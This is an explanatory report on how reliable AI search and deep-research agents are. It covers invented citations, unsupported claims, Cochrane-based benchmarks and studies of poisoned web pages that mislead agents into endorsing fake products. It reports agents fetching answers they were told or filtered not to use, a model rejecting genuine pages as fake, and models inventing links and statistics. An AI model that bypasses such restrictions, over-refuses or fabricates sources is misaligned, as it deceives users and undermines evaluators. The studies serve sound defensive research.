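Checking a statement that has a link beside it involves four separate questions: whether the page exists, whether it supports the statement, whether it is reliable, and whether the statement is true. An answer can pass any one of these checks and fail another.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether the pages cited by ten OpenAI, Google and Anthropic systems from 2025 or earlier exist. The researchers' software requested the pages at about 23,000 web addresses. If a request failed, it looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy meant that the page had existed but had since gone offline. If there was no copy, the researchers counted the address as invented.

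Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of addresses failed to load, and 3% to 13% were apparently invented. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but the true rate of invention may be somewhat lower, because the archive is incomplete and a real page it never saved looks the same as an invented one. None of the dead addresses from four of OpenAI's models with ordinary search had an archived copy, which suggests that these models were composing addresses rather than copying them from search results.

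Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight systems with ordinary search. But almost three quarters of the agents' addresses came from Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which had the highest rate of any system. OpenAI's deep research agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary systems, so long research doesn't have to produce false links. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent ties its citations more closely to the pages it has visited, but they couldn't inspect either system to check.

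Dead links are also fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because websites block automated requests, but most of a sample of these worked. In a preliminary trial, the small model GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the tool had just flagged, and 7.5% of its links remained dead.

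### Pages that don't support the claim

A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Xu and colleagues checked Google's AI Overviews for this problem by running 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of them. The researchers' software extracted 98,020 claims from the overviews and compared each with the full text of the pages its overview cited.

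It found clear support for 84.6% of the claims and support in broader terms for another 4.4%. The remaining 11.0% had no proper support. For 7.0%, none of the cited pages mentioned the claim; one overview, for example, listed AXS as selling tickets for the Coachella festival. Cited pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims, including the one about Artemis II, and disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

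The true rate of unsupported claims is probably lower than 11%. The software didn't read social media posts or videos, which overviews sometimes cite. If these supported every doubtful claim they might have been the source for, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The software also wrongly failed some claims about weather forecasts because the cited pages had changed by the time it read them. Even a low rate per claim affects many overviews, since each contains about 13 claims on average. The researchers counted only 42% of overviews as fully supported.

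A Popular Science article on AI search reported the finding as 11% of "results", which reads as one answer in nine. The researchers had also remarked that a reader of the summary alone could not detect the failure. The article applied this remark to the whole 11%, but in the paper it describes only the 2.7% of claims that a cited page contradicts. A checker that compared "11% of results are unsupported" with the article would find full support for it and would discover the mistake only by reading the paper, so it is usually worth tracing a claim to its original source.

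A later study found a much worse result for health questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, to Google in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual but had no citation. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Overviews were also more likely to have no citations for high-risk questions, where a poor answer could do more harm, than for low-risk ones (17.6% compared with 6.4%).

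Xu and colleagues found support for a much larger share of health claims (94.8%) than Agnoli and colleagues did, probably because the two studies measured different things. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which are mostly a few words long and produced only 74 health overviews. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench questions, which averaged 44 words and often described a particular patient. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked at the pages attached to each statement. Agnoli and colleagues also used a stricter checker. In 16 of its 19 disagreements with human coders, the humans found support where the checker had found none. The 56.7% figure includes a correction for this, but the correction is based on just 100 statements. Overviews probably match their sources less well on long medical questions, but the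 size of the gap is uncertain.

### Reliable sources and true claims

Both studies also examined how reliable the cited pages were. Xu and colleagues used website credibility scores from 0 to 1 that combine expert and public ratings. The sites that overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for everything on the first page of results. But people mostly read the top few results, and the first three were slightly more credible than the overviews' sources. Agnoli and colleagues compared overviews with the top five results and found that the pages cited in overviews did worse on four of six standard criteria for health websites. Overviews drew more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and less on hospitals and governments. So an overview's sources are no better than the pages a user would probably have clicked on.

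A system can cite credible sources and still misrepresent them. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of an overview's sources was largely unrelated to how well those sources supported its claims.

A claim can match its source and still be false, because the page can be wrong or out of date. Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy, and this score had no relation to how well their statements matched the cited pages. Both measurements are noisy, so they could have missed a weak relation, but a strong one should have been visible. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific false or harmful statement, 22.2% of overviews made it.

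A system can also make true claims without citing sources for them. *DREAM* (2026) tested an open-source research agent, Smolagents Open Deep Research, that scored 58 for factuality but less than 5 for citation integrity, because it rarely attached a source to a claim. To check that agent's report, a reader would have to find the sources themselves, even for the claims that are true.

A single overall score can hide all of this. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, grades research reports on 100 tasks adapted from requests by Perplexity's users. Each task has about 39 criteria, of which roughly 20 concern factual accuracy, 5 concern citations, and the rest cover analysis and presentation. A reader therefore can't tell from the overall score whether a report lost points for false claims, missing citations or dull writing. Overall scores ranged from 41.9% for OpenAI's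 o4-mini Deep Research to 70.5% for Perplexity's own system. Perplexity's first place on its own benchmark invites suspicion, although the ranking stayed the same when other companies' models did the grading. Perplexity built its system on Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 59.8% with standard search and programming tools, so the surrounding software added about 11 points.

DeepFact comes closer to measuring whether claims are true, because its checker and experts looked beyond a report's own citations to the wider literature. In its test set, 27% of the claims were unsupported, not counting the planted errors. The researchers had picked claims that were important or likely to be wrong, so the rate across whole reports is probably lower.

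### Why counting sources misleads

An agent that finds the same claim on three websites has stronger evidence for it if the websites are independent, meaning that they don't get their errors from one another or from a shared source.

Suppose a claim starts with a 20% probability of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, and each source is four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. Three independent sources that report the claim multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises them to 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. If the second and third sources copied the first, they would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true. Their likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at the 50% reached after the first source.

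Many real cases lie between full independence and pure copying. Suppose a source doing its own research would report the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, but each later source has a 50% chance of copying an earlier one instead. The second source then repeats the claim 90% of the time if it is true (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 60% of the time if it is false (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). Its likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and the third source's is the same.

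| Sources found | All independent | Later ones copy half the time | Later ones always copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Three | 94% | 69% | 50% |

An agent should therefore count the independent sources for a claim, not the pages that repeat it. Two newspapers may have rewritten the same press release, and ten websites may repeat the Popular Science figure without anyone having opened the paper. Identical wording suggests that pages share a source, and a shared mistake is even stronger evidence. Two checks by the same model aren't fully independent either, since both may rest on the same misunderstanding. Some people also publish the same false claim on many pages to create the appearance of agreement.

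Long lists of references deserve the same caution. In the study by Rao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research gave about 113 web addresses per question, far more than any other system. It also invented a larger share of its addresses than the others did.

### Drawing a conclusion from many studies

Checking claims one by one doesn't test whether an agent can weigh a body of evidence and reach the right conclusion. In medicine, a good standard to compare agents with is the systematic reviews published by Cochrane, an international network of researchers. For each review, a team gathers the studies on a question, judges their quality and summarises what they show. This can take more than two years.

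*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciConBench, a benchmark built from these reviews. Software rewrites each review's stated objective as a question and keeps the authors' conclusion as the reference answer. The benchmark had 9,107 questions in January 2026 and has grown to 9,214 through monthly updates. The main experiment used 268 reviews published after the original models' training data ended.

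An agent answers with one paragraph. Software splits both this paragraph and the reference into single facts, and a language model compares them using three measures:

factual precision = share of the agent's facts that the review supports × (1 − share that it contradicts)

factual recall = share of the reference facts that the agent's answer covers

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

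Suppose an agent states 20 facts, of which the review supports 12 and contradicts 2. Its precision is the share supported (0.6) times the share not contradicted (0.9), which is 0.54. If it also covers 4 of the 10 facts in the reference, its recall is 0.40 and its F1 is about 0.46. An agent can't raise its F1 just by writing more, because the extra facts tend to lower its precision.

An agent with web access could find the Cochrane review and copy its conclusion. To prevent this, the researchers built a "clean room", in which software inspects every search result and page before the agent receives it. The filter removes Cochrane's own pages, anything with the review's title, web pages that contain the word "Cochrane" and search results published after the review. In a check of 150 tool outputs, it caught about 97% of the material it should have blocked, including every copy of the reviews.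 It still needed a repair when DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced a review's identification number from memory and used it to fetch the article from a medical database.

### Looking up the answer

The table gives the F1 scores of the eight original systems. The researchers tested only GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro without tools.

| System | No tools | Unrestricted search | Published answer blocked |
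|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Deep Research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini Deep Research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Sonar Deep Research | – | 0.351 | 0.237 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DR Tulu | – | 0.175 | 0.145 |

Every system scored lower when the published answer was blocked, and the best score fell from 0.508 to 0.337. Much of the systems' apparent skill at weighing evidence came from finding a conclusion that someone else had already written. Jung adds, on a Princeton University blog, that the agents searched for the Cochrane articles even when instructed not to.

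The first column shows that GPT-5.1 scored higher with no tools than when searching in the clean room, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about the same either way. For these models, access to the underlying studies added almost nothing to what they could produce from stored knowledge.

Newer models do better. In September 2026 the researchers tested seven of them in the clean room on 185 newer reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, well above the earlier record, though on different reviews. The other six, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.299 and 0.324.

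Someone with a medical question would want an agent to find the Cochrane review, so the unrestricted scores are the better guide to practical use. These scores are still disappointing. Submitting the review's own conclusions gives an F1 of 0.95, so an agent that found the right review and reported it faithfully should have scored far above 0.508. The researchers read 20 of the agents' logs and found failures in drawing the conclusion in 18 and in finding or choosing sources in 6. Some agents retrieved the review but still turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment works. Others gave precise statistics that appeared in none of their sources.

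Gemini 3 Pro described "high-quality evidence" that the DASH diet, which doctors recommend for high blood pressure, prevents cardiovascular disease, but the Cochrane review rates the certainty of the evidence as low to very low. o3 Deep Research reported that large trials had found no significant benefit from early surgery for bleeding in the brain, but the review on that topic concludes that surgery may reduce deaths and improve recovery. An answer like this can be accurate about the trials it names and still give the wrong overall conclusion.

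Jung and colleagues also tested three services that people already use for health questions, all with unrestricted access to the web. Google AI Mode scored 0.361, Google AI Overviews scored 0.384, and OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, scored 0.522. More than half of the answers from each service contradicted the Cochrane review at least once. OpenEvidence covered only about half of the facts in the reference conclusions, and its score was barely higher than o3 Deep Research's.

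### How far to trust the standard

In the clean room, the reviews supported 45% of the facts that o3 Deep Research stated and contradicted 6%. They neither supported nor contradicted the other 49%, some of which were presumably true, so an F1 of 0.337 doesn't mean that two thirds of what the agent wrote was false. But an average answer contained about 30 facts, so 73% of answers included at least one that the reviews contradicted. The 73% figure is more useful to a patient than the 6% figure, because a patient won't know which fact is wrong.

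The 0.95 for the authors' own conclusions doesn't show how well human experts would do either. A second team of experts would probably score lower, perhaps a good deal lower, because they would choose different details and word them differently. Nobody has measured this, because repeating a Cochrane review is so much work.

Jung and colleagues note that the reviews rest on human judgement, lean towards Western clinical research and can go out of date. With an outdated review, an agent that finds a decisive new trial would be marked down for a correct answer. This is probably uncommon, since most reviews keep their conclusions when updated and the experiment used recent reviews.

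Doctors also disagree about whether a review supports a given fact. When two of them independently labelled the agents' facts as supported, contradicted or neither, they agreed on 69%. Their Cohen's kappa was a moderate 0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more often on whether an answer covered a fact from the reference (83%, with a kappa of 0.66). A third doctor settled the disputes. The grading model's labels matched those of the first two doctors about as often as the two doctors' labels matched each other.

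Random disagreements of this kind largely cancel out over thousands of facts, so they can't explain a fall from 0.508 to 0.337, but a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between two models is too small to be meaningful. A consistent bias would be more serious. The grading model sometimes treats synonymous medical terms as different, which would penalise an agent that paraphrases the evidence.

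## What happens when pages are false or misleading

An agent that reports its sources accurately will also repeat their mistakes. Some people exploit this with poisoned pages, which they write or alter to make an agent believe or recommend something false. An accurate page can also mislead an agent if it answers a slightly different question from the one the agent is researching.

### A fitness tracker that never existed

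In March 2026, reporters at China's state broadcaster invented a smart wristband called Apollo-9 for an annual television programme on consumer rights. It supposedly had quantum-entanglement sensors and could measure blood glucose without a needle. Cheng's *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (2026) reports that two mainstream AI models began recommending the wristband within hours after about a dozen promotional articles appeared. China Media Project's *AI poisoning* (2026) adds that several platforms were recommending it three days later. According to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), some users still got the recommendation a day after the broadcast exposed the hoax, although most chatbots soon corrected their answers.

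ByteDance said that its chatbot, Doubao, was unaffected. Alibaba said that such techniques did not affect the core reasoning ability of its Qwen model, but even a model that reasons well can recommend a fake product if every page it finds about the product is fake.

News reports often call this "data poisoning", a term that also covers tampering with the text a model learns from. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes on a web page falsely ranking its author as the best hot-dog eater in technology journalism. Within a day, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the paper's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching, not through training, because developers don't retrain their models overnight. The same goes for Apollo-9. This kind of error is easier to fix than one learned in training, since a chatbot can stop repeating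 a false page as soon as its search tool stops returning it.

Companies already pay for influence over AI answers. The Star puts the Chinese market for "generative engine optimisation", the business of making content more prominent in those answers, at almost 35 billion yuan in 2025, 67% more than the year before. Much of this work is legal. But one boiler manufacturer bought a six-month package, and AI-written articles posted from thousands of accounts put it at the top of AI assistants' recommendations while the package lasted.

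Niche topics are the easiest to manipulate because there are few other pages to compare. An invented product is the extreme case, because accurate pages don't mention it and the model has no stored knowledge to check it against, as with the recent facts in LiveBrowseComp. The Apollo-9 demonstration doesn't show how often false pages like these mislead agents. Measuring that takes a controlled experiment.

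### One false article among thousands

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) used GPT-5 to invent four small worlds with their own laws, companies and news sites, with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 websites. Because the worlds are fictional, a model can't answer questions about them from memory. Shah and Ozgur also discarded questions that GPT-5 could guess without searching. They put the remaining 587 questions to six OpenAI models, ten times each, with an ordinary search tool. They then repeated the test with one false article at the top of the first set of search results, while keeping all the true articles available.

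One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles gave the right figure, $2.5 million. A false article gave $8.7 million, cited a study that didn't exist and called the right figure a common mistake. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, read only the false article and repeated its figure with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

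| | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People | 98% | 93% |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost nothing correctly in either condition, so they reveal little about the effect of the article.

GPT-5 used its tools 6.61 times per question when the false article was present and 6.45 times when it wasn't, so the conflict between sources led to almost no extra searching. The models' accuracy collapsed while their confidence stayed high, which made their calibration (how closely their stated confidence matched the share of answers they got right) much worse. This happened even though the models were told in the prompt to be sceptical, warned of fabricated articles and advised to compare several sources.

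The human scores come from only 50 questions in one of the four worlds, so the gap between 98% and 93% is two or three questions. Each question also came up twice, once with the false article and once without it, so a person who had already found the right answer may have remembered it. Shah and Ozgur present the human test only as evidence that the questions can be answered, which seems right. GPT-5, the newest model tested, is now old, so the experiment is more useful for learning how agents can go wrong than for estimating how often current ones do.

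### Rank, repetition and apparent agreement

Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents treat a high position in the search results as a sign of reliability. But they tested the false article only at the top of the results, and two later studies that varied the position found that it hardly mattered.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested deep research agents on 100 tasks. The researchers added documents supporting a false conclusion to the search results and counted how many of the final reports endorsed it. With the false documents at the front of the results, 66.2% did, compared with 64.5% when they were at the back. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect of position on Gemini 3 Flash either. A page still has to rank high enough for the agent to see it. Position presumably also matters for an agent that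 reads only the first result, as GPT-4o did in the penalty example.

Misleading pages have a larger effect when they seem to agree with one another, at least on some models. Chen and colleagues gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and mixed pages promoting a particular product or service into real search results. A single page that seemed to come from an authoritative institution got the models to recommend what it promoted 14.2% of the time, on average. Several pages that seemed to agree independently raised this to 24.8%, and pages that also cited one another raised it to 37.2%. Instructions hidden in a page almost never got the models to make the recommendation.

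In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, adding copies of the same page did not change how often the model endorsed the promoted product, but adding different-looking pages did. It endorsed the product 39% of the time with one such page, 55% with two and 77% with three. The model was right to ignore the copies, but it mistakenly treated the different-looking pages as independent sources when they shared an origin.

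Zhu and colleagues found a different pattern in the open-source agents they tested, where adding more false documents after the first had little effect. No reports reached the false conclusion when there were no false documents. The rate was 54.7% with one false document, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. The number of documents mattered more for Gemini Deep Research, whose rate rose from 27% with one to 54% with three. Both tests in which extra sources clearly made things worse were therefore on Google systems, so other companies' models may respond less to apparent agreement among sources.

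Models also differ widely in how easily poisoned pages influence them. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the promoted product and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 0.8% of cases, compared with 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Searching more doesn't explain the low rates, since Claude averaged 2.3 searches per question and GPT-5.4 mini 1.4, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.9 and still endorsed the product in 9.1% of cases. Claude often noted that the suspicious pages might be part of a coordinated campaign, then based its answer on the other pages.

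A poisoned page can also influence an answer without getting its product recommended. When agents saw pages that cited one another but didn't endorse the product, 15% of their answers still moved noticeably towards the false claim.

### Newer agents and more persuasive pages

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents built on newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its benchmark, HAE-GEO, combines 72,039 real pages with poisoned pages about 154 fictitious brands in eight categories, including sunscreen, power banks and baby food.

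The researchers kept the fake brands and the false claims about them the same and varied only how persuasive the pages were. "Plain" pages simply praise the brand. "Disguised" pages put the praise inside an ordinary-looking guide or review, and "corroborated" pages appear to support that praise with ratings, certificates and test reports from several sources. There were 770 poisoned pages at each level.

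Each agent answered 120 questions, first with a standard prompt and then with one that warned of fake brands and disguised advertising and told it to look for independent evidence. The table shows how often agents endorsed a fake brand after seeing it, counting even weak recommendations such as "worth considering".

| Model | Plain | Disguised | Corroborated | Plain, warned | Disguised, warned | Corroborated, warned |
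|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 19.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 49.2% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 24.2% | 18.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 50.0% | 60.9% | 34.4% | 47.6% | 39.1% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% | 63.8% | 65.1% | 54.7% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 43.8% | 37.7% | 40.3% | 29.7% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
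| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 45.2% | 31.7% | 25.0% | 24.6% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.7% | 59.3% | 69.4% | 35.5% | 42.6% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53.1% | 67.7% | 64.5% | 26.6% | 36.7% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.9% | 37.7% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 30.6% | 37.5% |
| Average | 43.4% | 48.0% | 51.0% | 28.6% | 36.2% | 38.8% |

The warning helped most agents but barely helped GPT-5.6 Sol. With or without the warning, endorsement rose on average as the pages became more persuasive. These averages are more reliable than the figures for single models, which each come from only about 60 runs and have a standard error of roughly 6 percentage points, so many of the ups and downs within a row could be chance.

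These rates are much higher than the 0% that Chen and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model than Opus 4.8. Newer Claude models are unlikely to have become so much easier to mislead, so the rate evidently depends a great deal on the setting. Bi and colleagues used Chinese questions about everyday products and a closed collection of pages, whereas Chen and colleagues placed at most three promotional pages among ten real search results. Neither study shows how often agents endorse fake products on the open web.

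Bi and colleagues also tested whether repeated searching helps, by comparing the full agent with a version that searched once, received the text of the top pages and had to answer immediately. For both models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, the full agent endorsed fewer fake brands, with and without the warning. This was true even when both versions had seen a poisoned page, so the full agent wasn't just avoiding such pages. But it wasn't reliably better at recognising what was wrong with them. Perhaps its extra searches turned up more real products to recommend.

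Turning on the models' explicit reasoning had a clearer benefit. It lowered Kimi K3's endorsement rate from 47.8% to 38.1% without the warning and from 30.1% to 21.3% with it. Qwen3.8-27B's rate fell from 50.3% to 34.2% without the warning and from 43.3% to 23.5% with it. Both models also got better at identifying the unreliable evidence.

### Checking a brand that doesn't exist

The warning raised the share of runs with an independent check from about 2% to 17%. Bi and colleagues counted a check only if the agent searched for evidence about the brand and then opened a new, genuine page with substantive information. This standard is strict because genuine pages contain little about a brand that doesn't exist. An agent that looked for independent reviews and found none had good reason to be suspicious, but its search didn't count. Warned agents therefore probably tried to check in more than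 17% of runs.

Warned agents carried out these checks equally often at all three levels of persuasiveness, but they endorsed more fake brands when the evidence was more persuasive. Most of their resistance can't have come from successful checks, because even with corroborated pages, about 61% of warned runs avoided endorsing the fake brand, while only 17% included a check. In the runs that avoided it without a check, the agent may have been cautious about an unfamiliar name or preferred another product.

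There is very little evidence on whether agents can reject a false claim after accepting it. Bi and colleagues looked for runs in which an agent first treated a fake brand as a candidate and then checked it. With the warning, agents dropped the brand in 9 of 11 such runs for plain pages, 6 of 9 for disguised pages and 2 of 3 for corroborated ones. Agents rarely went back to check a brand they had already accepted, but when they did, they usually dropped it (17 of 23 runs). The study's abstract instead describes recovery after verification as rare. The samples are too small to tell whether more persuasive evidence makes recovery harder.

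### False evidence in long research reports

A deep research agent reads many documents before it writes, which gives it more chances to notice a contradiction. This helps only if the false evidence arrives early enough for the agent to find contrary evidence in later searches. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the open-source agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the false evidence was there from the start, and in 44.2% when it arrived halfway through the research. The rate rose to 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report.

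A document's presentation also affected whether agents adopted its conclusions. They did so in 61.0% of reports when the document was styled as a research paper, compared with 37.5% when it was styled as a social media post. Attributing a document to a prestigious institution had a smaller effect on the open-source agents but a very large one on Gemini Deep Research, which adopted 54% of the conclusions from high-authority sources and 8% from low-authority ones. Some caution about obscure sources is sensible, but a document's style or an institution's name is easy to fake.

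The models could recognise the false documents when asked to. Five models with search tools had examined each of the 5,933 documents separately, and all five had judged every one misleading. They were unanimous partly because the researchers had revised or removed any document that a model accepted. But research agents powered by three of the same models adopted the false conclusions in more than half of their reports. The earlier check only required the models to judge a document, whereas the agents were trying to answer a broader question and could use a document without ever testing it.

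### True facts that answer a different question

At the 2017 Oscars, the presenters first announced *La La Land* as Best Picture, although the winner was *Moonlight*. An accurate page about the mistake can still mislead an agent that is looking for the winner. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use an example of this kind in *Lazy Grounding* to explain an error that ordinary fact-checking won't catch. The agent takes a true fact, possibly from an excellent source, and uses it to answer the wrong question.

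The researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and, for each question, wrote a similar one with a different answer. They then asked the agent the original question, but added documents to its search results that correctly answered the similar one. Three models attempted every question three times in each condition.

Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was for Tongyi DeepResearch on the xbench benchmark, where accuracy fell 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52.0%. In every combination, some of the agent's answers matched the neighbouring question instead of the one it had received.

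On the same benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points. The added documents appeared in its search results, as they did in Tongyi's, but Gemini opened one in 2 of 100 runs, compared with 74 for Tongyi. Choosing carefully which pages to open may therefore protect an agent before it has to judge the evidence.

Related facts can also help. Gemini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 43.0% to 52.3% with the extra documents, and in one case Gemini used a related but wrong answer as a clue to the right one. Blocking every page that doesn't answer the exact question would remove such clues, so the agent has to work out what each page supports.

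### What defences achieve and what they cost

Most of the defences researchers have measured are instructions to be more careful. The table shows how often agents gave the false or mismatched answer with and without each defence. The figures for Bi and colleagues are averages across all ten models and all three levels of persuasiveness.

| Defence | Study and system | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
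| Warning about fake brands and advertising | Bi and colleagues, ten agents | 47% | 35% |
| Prompt to scrutinise and compare sources | Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% |
| The same prompt | Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% |
| The same prompt | Chen and colleagues, MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% |
| Prompt to corroborate evidence | Zhu and colleagues, one agent with three models | 60–76% | 37–57% |
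| Second agent that checks the finished report | Zhu and colleagues, same systems | 60–76% | 20–58% |
| Both together | Zhu and colleagues, same systems | 60–76% | 15–62% |
| Prompt to match evidence to the question | Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 mini | 20.7% | 14.3% |

None of these defences comes close to solving the problem. A second agent that checked the report sometimes helped a lot, but it used the same search results as the first agent and could find the same false documents again. With the weakest of the three models, using both defences was slightly worse than using either alone (62%, compared with 57% and 58%).

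An agent can give a particular false answer less often without giving many more correct ones. The prompt to match evidence to the question reduced GPT-5 mini's use of the neighbouring answer by 6.4 percentage points, but its accuracy with the misleading documents rose by only 1.7 points, from 52.0% to 53.7%, because it often gave a different wrong answer instead. The prompt did no harm when the misleading documents were absent.

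In HAE-GEO's tests with poisoned pages, the warning lowered the ten agents' average usefulness score from 1.75 to 1.60 on a scale of 0 to 2. The answers may not have been less useful, though, because the model that graded them wasn't told which brands were fake and could give an agent credit for recommending them. This would explain why agents without the warning scored higher with poisoned pages (1.75) than without them (1.42). The warning made no difference to the average when there were no poisoned pages. In the tests with poisoned pages, it also made the agents use about a quarter more tokens.

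False statements are difficult to filter out before an agent uses them because they look like ordinary information. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested defences for agents that save information for later tasks, where a single false statement can keep causing errors. A filter that screened the content of new memories blocked none of 360 false ones. Favouring memories from trusted channels gave mixed results, and in one experiment the results were statistically indistinguishable from those with no defence.

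Agents can also be too suspicious of genuine pages. Chen and colleagues found this when they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recommend an add-on for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant, in ten high-stakes situations, such as managing payroll. All the search results were genuine, but Claude gave no useful answer in any of the ten situations, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4 mini gave sensible answers to all ten questions. But when the researchers added poisoned pages, it recommended a fake add-on every time and supplied the command to install it, even though it had endorsed almost none of the fake products in the main experiment.

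## Information that is closed, private or never written down

Agents can also go wrong because they never see the evidence that would settle a question. A web page may require a login or subscription, block automated visitors, be missing from search engines, or no longer exist. Other facts exist only in private records or people's memories.

### Pages that don't load or no longer exist

In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) requested 7,293 pages over three days in October, using a simple program that didn't run the scripts that fill in many modern pages. About two thirds of the pages were sources cited in ExpertQA, a collection of expert-checked answers. Sites refused 21.5% of the requests. Another 60.2% returned the code 200, which signals success, but about a fifth of these responses contained error messages, human-verification checks or empty page frames instead of the page's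 main content. The program got the main content of roughly half the pages. Agents with better software can read more, so this figure applies only to the basic method tested here.

A deleted page is hard to recognise if the site still returns a success code. Zhang also requested random addresses that had never existed, and 13.1% of the sites that answered returned a success code, some of them with their homepage. The link checks by Rao and colleagues relied on these codes, so some of the links they counted as working were probably dead. The Pew Research Center, in *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), found that 38% of a sample of pages from 2013 were gone ten years later. Pew counted a page as lost only if the site returned an error, so the true share is probably higher. An archive may still have a copy, but the copy only shows what the page said on the day the archive saved it.

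Other pages are online but missing from search indexes. The owner may have asked search engines to leave a page out, or no other page may link to it. Many public registers display a record only when someone fills in a form, so a search engine may list the register's front page but none of its records. Nobody has a reliable count of unindexed pages.

Even when a page loads, an agent may receive an old or incomplete version. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put unguessable codes in test pages and asked AI services to report them. xAI's service read only the first 0.5 MB of a page, and no service read content that appeared only through JavaScript. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also answered questions from copies they had fetched for other users. These copies could be out of date by 30 minutes to more than a day, and the answers didn't show how old they were. An agent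 could therefore miss a bridge closure announced that morning, even if it checked the road authority's own page.

A site's design also affects how well agents can use it. Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026), in *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, built two versions of an online shop with the same products and prices. Agents using three older models fully completed 49.3% of their tasks on the ordinary version and 89.3% on a version that also supplied product data in structured files, labelled its buttons more clearly and dated its information. The researchers designed both sites, so other shops may see a smaller gain.

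Jaradeh and Auer argue in *Deep Research in the Era of Agentic AI* that paywalls bias agents towards open-access papers. They also point out that some specialist databases, such as one of crystal structures used in materials science, offer no automated access. The bias is plausible, but they didn't measure it in agents, and Zhang's results complicate it. Among the ExpertQA sources, four hosts accounted for 67% of the verification and block pages returned with a success code. Two of them, MDPI and BioMed Central, publish open-access research, so an agent may be unable to read a paper that is free for people to read.

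### How sites refuse automated visitors

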